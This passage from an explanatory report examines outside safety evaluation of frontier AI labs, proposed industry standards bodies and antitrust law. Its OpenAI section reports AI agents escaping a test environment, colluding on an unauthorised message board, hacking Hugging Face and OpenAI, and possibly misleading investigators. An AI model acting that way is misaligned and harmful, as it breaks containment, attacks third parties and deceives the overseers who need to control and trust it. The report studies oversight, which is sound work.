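METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so it avoids the worst problem of the Gujarat auditors. METR says donations fund it. It has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that it cannot remove. It does accept free access to developers' models. Anthropic provided this for the November study, and METR used it mostly to analyse data. Developers' models are also useful for METR's other research and engineering, so free access has some financial value to it.

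Donors can also create conflicts of interest. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The link is old and indirect, and METR's criticism of both risk reports suggests that it is not lenient with Anthropic. But people who fund AI safety work and people who run AI companies often know each other well, and an evaluator that depends on donations cannot easily avoid such ties.

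Access is a bigger concern than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Three were done without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models, while METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. METR could test a released model without an invitation, but it could not have seen the private risk report or the internal models without one. Anthropic could also replace METR with a more agreeable evaluator, though people would probably notice if it did this soon after a harsh report.

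The November findings were also less damaging to Anthropic than they might seem, because the news that its models are improving twice as fast will alarm people worried about AI but may delight investors about to buy its shares. A finding that alarmed both groups, such as a serious accident the company had kept quiet, would better test METR's independence.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said the comparison with banks worked against Anthropic because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped every leading developer would follow Anthropic's example.

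Krell's worry seems justified. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about 27 weeks of work. INPO's inspection of a single nuclear plant took around 20 people five or six weeks in 2011, or at least 100 weeks of work if they were all there throughout. METR was answering only one question, but the October arrangement covers risks, incidents and safety practices across the whole company.

### What developers do with bad news

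METR's findings did not require Anthropic to change anything, and Anthropic was going to decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic already had. The blogger thezvi included her comment in a review, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and thought the findings should not have surprised anyone, since the developers had been saying similar things for months. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures.

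Developers have seldom responded clearly in public to earlier findings by outsiders. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, 211 identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or at a particular developer, judged by the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

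The researchers then checked how each company had responded to those 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had said that it was responding to that finding. The remedy also had to be proportionate to the problem. Companies had met these criteria for 25 of the findings, or 14 percent. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding action.

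Developers may have acted on some of the other 86 percent. The study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. Developers have good reasons to keep some fixes quiet, since describing a new safeguard can help an attacker get around it. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace. The study measures how often the public can tell that an evaluation made a difference, so the true rate of fixes is probably higher.

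An embedded evaluator could help find out how much higher. It can check whether engineers have fixed a flaw, then report that they have without explaining how. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. INPO requires each nuclear plant to state in writing how it will deal with every problem its inspectors find. Anthropic could promise to do the same for METR's findings without waiting for a law.

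## OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI brought METR in to investigate an accident two weeks before METR began its study at Anthropic. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to its San Francisco offices to study how the agents had behaved. In November, OpenAI agreed to longer visits from METR and three other organisations, which it calls assessors.

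### The Hugging Face investigation

The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let them answer. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the attack.

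METR had publicly asked for outside experts to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, however, the researchers could not run the main model, which was unreleased, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

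The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first selected about 285 records of agents at work and gave the researchers two days to study them. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August for two days each time. By the end they had about 1,300 records, plus 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They had also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

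The three researchers had six days. Reading all the records themselves would have meant about 72 a day each, and most were extremely long. They worked until ten at night and left most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk found the model "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, and the researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

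The assessors checked whether OpenAI had given them enough material by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Other evaluators could use this technique when they depend on a developer's own files, but it works only if the list of messages is nearly complete, and OpenAI supplied that list too.

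METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

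OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR needs good relationships with developers and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators admit this so openly, and their admission confirms that an evaluator can feel pressure to be agreeable without taking any money.

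The public still learned a great deal from the investigation. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months of the agents' misbehaviour, while METR's 91-page report covered mainly one week. METR's report described how roughly 1,200 agents that should have been unable to contact each other had organised themselves, and how roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found METR's report far more alarming than OpenAI's, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture.

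Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, objected that the outsiders had seen only a small part of the incident. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems, which he thought probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of that break-in, though there is an independent account of what the agents did to another company.

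### The four assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside them. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI that same week.

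The assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo had argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. The table shows the terms as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's extracts from OpenAI's announcement. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

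| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour? | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct faults? |
| Length | Four months | A first phase covering one training run | Six weeks from early December | A continuing collaboration |
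| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Samples of models and records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, past records and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Employees approved by OpenAI | Researchers, as the assessment requires | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers |
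| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo is sending six people. If they all work full-time, they will do about 100 person-weeks of work, nearly four times as much as METR did for its November study of Anthropic. That is also roughly the amount of labor INPO used to inspect one nuclear plant in 2011.

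METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment, this time of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI intends it to be broader than an earlier exercise.

Transluce's task may be the most useful for judging OpenAI's other safety claims, since passing a poor test shows very little about a model's safety. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models.

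### From an agreed question to a published report

OpenAI and each assessor agree on what the assessment will cover, and OpenAI then provides access to match. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not because the information is unflattering. The intellectual property exception could cover a lot, because almost everything about how a company trains its best model is commercially valuable. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

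Transluce staff also need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is sensible, because an evaluator may know rivals' secrets or have a personal stake in a rival. But a company could also use this power to keep out someone known for asking difficult questions. Transluce could discourage this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejects, as it plans to do with refused requests for access.

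The assessors' ties to OpenAI vary. Transluce accepts computing power, devices and temporary office space from OpenAI but no payment. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, so it may end up examining methods that its own research has influenced. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire is still in the awkward position of assessing a possible future buyer.

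Once on site, Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to add people to the list. Even so, the rule would seriously hinder someone in the position of the engineers who reported Peach Bottom's sleeping operators to the regulator.

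Apollo also needs more than an employee's word before it can publish a claim. For example, if an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test before using a new model inside the company, Apollo can look for independent proof or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

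This rule has some advantages, since the engineer may be mistaken and a company is easier to hold to a formal statement than to an informal remark. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested that the records it supplied were unredacted, which the researchers could not have verified themselves. But OpenAI will have the least reason to confirm the most damaging claims, and a reader told only that it declined to confirm an unspecified claim cannot tell whether the claim was trivial.

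OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can have information removed from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Both assessors can say how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for OpenAI's review. A three-month review, for example, would last twice as long as the assessment, and OpenAI might have replaced the models by then.

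Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is more restrictive than ordinary redaction. The Hugging Face attack mostly involved an internal model, so Transluce could discover a similar danger and be unable to tell the public about it.

Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring disputes over access or redactions to it. INPO's president similarly went to the board of Peach Bottom's owner, but the regulator had already closed the plant. OpenAI's committee could ignore Transluce without facing comparable regulatory action.

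### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's answer

On 12 September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". The November terms do not keep that promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published almost seven weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot, argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access that employees have. Anthropic's October terms for METR came much closer to that level of access.

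As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge. It asks a company to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether its internal controls work, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). That article's summary of the accord doesn't include any requirement about what an auditor must be able to see.

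Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Messages can reveal even more, because employees wrote them without an assessor in mind. OpenAI could reply that employees would write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read everything. Nuclear operators made the same argument for keeping event reports secret. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors search the channels where staff discuss the model or incident under examination.

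Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and has given each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Different terms can be reasonable, since examining training records requires different access from reviewing tests. But they make it harder to tell whether an assessor found less because there were fewer problems or because it had less access.

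The most important omission may be that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. Even if all four are done well, they could miss managers ignoring a rule the company had announced. thezvi considers checking compliance an evaluator's main job. METR did some of this at Anthropic when it compared the public and private versions of a risk report.

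OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is more access than most evaluators have had, and OpenAI offered it voluntarily.

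The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Evaluators already had AEF-1, METR had published its own conditions in October, and Anthropic had shown the next day that a competitor could accept broader access. OpenAI's promise to do better will be easier to judge in early 2027, when it and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks. Transluce should then get broader access and information about how test results affect release decisions.

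### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of passing some of it to an outside AI safety organisation, but does not identify the information or the organisation.

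The researchers gave their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but had not said which communication or what was wrong with it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

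Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers said in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

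OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had fired anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express published the text of their reply in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

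Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Companies usually keep the details of dismissals private, and an employee who works with an evaluator can still break confidentiality rules. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors it announced five weeks later, but it offered less than Altman had promised. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to bargain after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

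Whether or not the firings were fair, they affect other employees, who know that the person OpenAI assigned to talk to METR lost his job and says nobody told him what he had done wrong. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will find it safest to tell an assessor very little. Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI's list of approved interviewees could reduce this fear, since employees on it have permission to speak, but the list does not necessarily include the subjects they may discuss. The attestation rule may also expose them as sources. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only two approved employees could have known, the company has at least an even chance of guessing who said it.

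Airlines deal with a similar problem by removing names from pilots' reports and forbidding anyone to use shared data to punish them. OpenAI could not easily copy the first measure, because so few people work on any one model. But it could give staff written rules on what they may tell each assessor and promise not to punish honest mistakes under those rules. It could also let the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor. The assessors could publish how many employees they asked to interview, how many OpenAI refused to approve and how many declined to talk.

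## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a new private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write common rules for outside evaluations. Each company currently sets its own terms for outside evaluators, so METR can do much more inside Anthropic than inside OpenAI. Most public information about SAFA comes from unnamed people who talked to one news outlet, and the body had apparently not opened by 4 December 2026.

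### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues had proposed something similar in October 2023, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators had bad incentives and that nobody was coordinating their work. The consortium would have included both developers and evaluators, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, admitted only developers. It would also have helped coordinate the response when a test revealed a danger.

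The current plan grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. The industry would provide most of the money and the federal government would oversee it. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. The body would work like this:

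1. It would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from.
2. The developer would voluntarily share the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test the model for dangerous skills, for instance in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that touched on national security.
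4. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

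A developer that allowed the full 30 days, or about 21 working days, would just meet AEF-1's figure of 20 business days for an independent evaluation. But "up to" 30 days could also allow a shorter evaluation, such as the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra.

The essay appealed to people who seldom agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

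Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the SEC would have overseen the new body. Hassabis told Axios he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

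The proposal then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, by 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the lack of support to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved, which was hard to do with Meta and Nvidia opposed.

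The three companies had already been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration three days after the essay. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA would therefore lack FINRA's two main sources of strength: a law requiring firms to join and supervision by a federal agency.

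### What SAFA would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned jobs. Nobody has published draft rules, but recent events suggest what each job could involve:

- SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release. It could, for example, set a minimum length for an evaluation and say what access the evaluator needs.
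- It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. The public learned of Google's break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular had told the developers concerned, and a guideline could set a shorter deadline.
- It would define what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice. A definition of "employee-like access", which Altman promised, could settle whether evaluators may read internal messages and choose whom to interview.
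- It would set qualifications for independent auditors. These could cover financial ties to a developer as well as technical skill.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and they wanted SAFA to do more. Kahn reports that CAISI also lost its director in July after about three months. But if SAFA ran tests, it would compete with the evaluators whose qualifications it set. It would also have to guard early copies of every leading developer's models, which Nguyen and colleagues think would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

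The division of work between SAFA and CAISI was also undecided. Some overlap could be useful, because one tester might catch what the other misses. But if they disagreed about a model, its developer would probably quote the more reassuring result, unless the two had agreed in advance how to settle disagreements.

It was also unclear which developers would have to join. 李 reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks for deciding this, but without a law, a developer whose models met them could decline to take part.

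The reports do not explain what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. It could presumably expel the member or publish a bad result, if its members agreed to give it those powers.

The group had considered prominent people from both political parties. Its candidates for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on a list of candidates for chair. The group had not formally approached some of these people.

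Two possible scientific advisers to SAFA could have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which would presumably need to meet SAFA's qualifications for auditors. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would have ties to both a government tester and a developer while advising the intermediary between them. Few people understand these tests well, so excluding everyone with such ties might leave no competent advisers. SAFA could still keep its advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

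One news aggregator wrote in early October that SAFA had launched, but no established outlet appears to have confirmed this by 4 December. Hassabis may have more time for the project. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stepped down in August from running Google's AI efforts, remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy.

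### The White House accord

The government adopted a looser arrangement five days after the report about SAFA. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a four-point plan. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

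The accord carries no penalties and at first had no dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The White House statement reported by CNA gives this timetable:

| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a process for introducing them | Have minimum standards in place |
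| Internal team to monitor model safety | Form it | |
| External auditor | Hire one | |
| Independent committee of the company's board | | Aim to have it meet and review compliance |

The controls are supposed to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a sensible priority after the break-ins of 2026. However, a company only has to hire an auditor by the December deadline, so it could comply before the auditor has examined anything. The minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month later.

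The companies also have to choose their auditors before SAFA is likely to have said who is qualified. They may end up with long contracts that don't meet the new standards. They could avoid this by keeping the first contracts short, or by promising now to update them to match SAFA's rules.

The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the earlier order. A weak commitment from six companies that the government later tightens could be more useful than a strict one from three. So far the White House can threaten the companies with little except embarrassment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House task force and is familiar with stronger enforcement from his time as chair of the SEC.

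### Three antitrust cases

A standards body also needs to stay within competition law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, even for a worthy purpose, and a business that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on the equipment, which could have helped clean up the air sooner. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete over it, and not to install any new device before a date they had all accepted. It also alleged that in 1964 they had tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

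The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* describes a similar case in which European regulators later fined carmakers about $1 billion. The companies had worked together on equipment that cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

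The danger for AI is that developers might share safety research and then quietly agree that none of them will be much safer than the rest. A developer with unusually good safeguards normally has an advantage with careful customers. Its rivals would save money if a common standard set the maximum level of safety as well as the minimum.

The other two cases concern companies that used a standards body against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the competitors sold devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. The society, a nonprofit, wrote a boiler safety code that most states had made law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market until Hydrolevel won an important customer with a version that waited briefly before shutting off the fuel.

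A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the society's committee on that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the committee's chairman and planned a letter to the society asking whether a delay was acceptable. The chairman drafted the reply, which suggested that a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it.

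*Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the National Electrical Code, the same wiring rules that made the UL label valuable. Indian Head proposed that the code allow plastic pipes for electrical wires. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel pipes for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code. The companies paid the recruits' expenses, and the recruits voted against plastic at the 1980 annual meeting. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

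A jury found against Allied even though it had not broken the association's voting rules. Allied argued that it was trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, and that antitrust law exempts such lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, but accepted that private standards can benefit the public if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result.

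SAFA would be exposed to both kinds of abuse. Suppose an employee of one member sits on a committee that interprets SAFA's rules, and a new competitor's model is due in a month. If the employee persuades the committee to call the competitor's safeguards inadequate, SAFA could be liable even if its board knew nothing about it. A packed vote is a smaller danger in a body with three founders, because the rival would have no vote and the founders could decide against it without recruiting anyone.

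### Which agreements look safe

Courts have not ruled on safety agreements between AI developers, so the following ratings are only a rough guide. They draw on the three cases and the views of antitrust lawyers.

| Agreement between developers | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same method to measure hacking skill | Low | Customers can compare models more easily, and each developer still makes its own decisions |
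| Warn each other about jailbreaks and attacks | Low | The information is technical and says nothing about prices or plans |
| Accept only auditors with certain qualifications | Medium | Strict or vague qualifications could keep out a rival or a critical auditor |
| Refuse to do business with a developer that fails a test | High | The members could use the test to exclude a competitor |
| Agree not to exceed a common safety standard | High | The members would stop competing over safety |
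| Agree on release dates or limits on training | High | The members would restrict what they offer customers |

In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be an antitrust problem, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreed slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

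The firm adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to the harm they actually cause, instead of three times that amount. A 2004 amendment extended this limit to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the participating companies. A closed group of three developers might not qualify.

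How the companies describe an agreement could also matter. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have worked together on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought an agreement that prevents a catastrophe promotes competition and should therefore be lawful. A court would still ask whether a less restrictive agreement could have prevented the same catastrophe.

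If every developer submits its models to SAFA for the 30-day review described in Hassabis's essay, SAFA's staff will know when each one plans its next release. They would have to keep this from the board if it included representatives of rival developers.

Federal oversight would have reduced the legal risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit over commissions that brokers had fixed through the exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise the rates. A body created by executive order might not have had the same protection, but it would have been in a stronger position than one that three competitors run by themselves.

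### The request for an exemption

At least some developers asked for special treatment. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Amodei used a September essay to request a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

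OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. His remark does not conflict with the requests, because those talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown.

Officials were mostly unenthusiastic. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had already said in April, after reports that the three companies were sharing information about Chinese copying, that the division was monitoring such cooperation (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in the autumn that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the big developers would use the combination to keep competitors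 out. The antitrust division's new head, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption.

This is a reasonable answer for shared tests and warnings, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know exactly which kinds of cooperation are legal. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral points out that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared. A developer can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to challenge the plan, but a favourable reply would not stop a competitor from suing.

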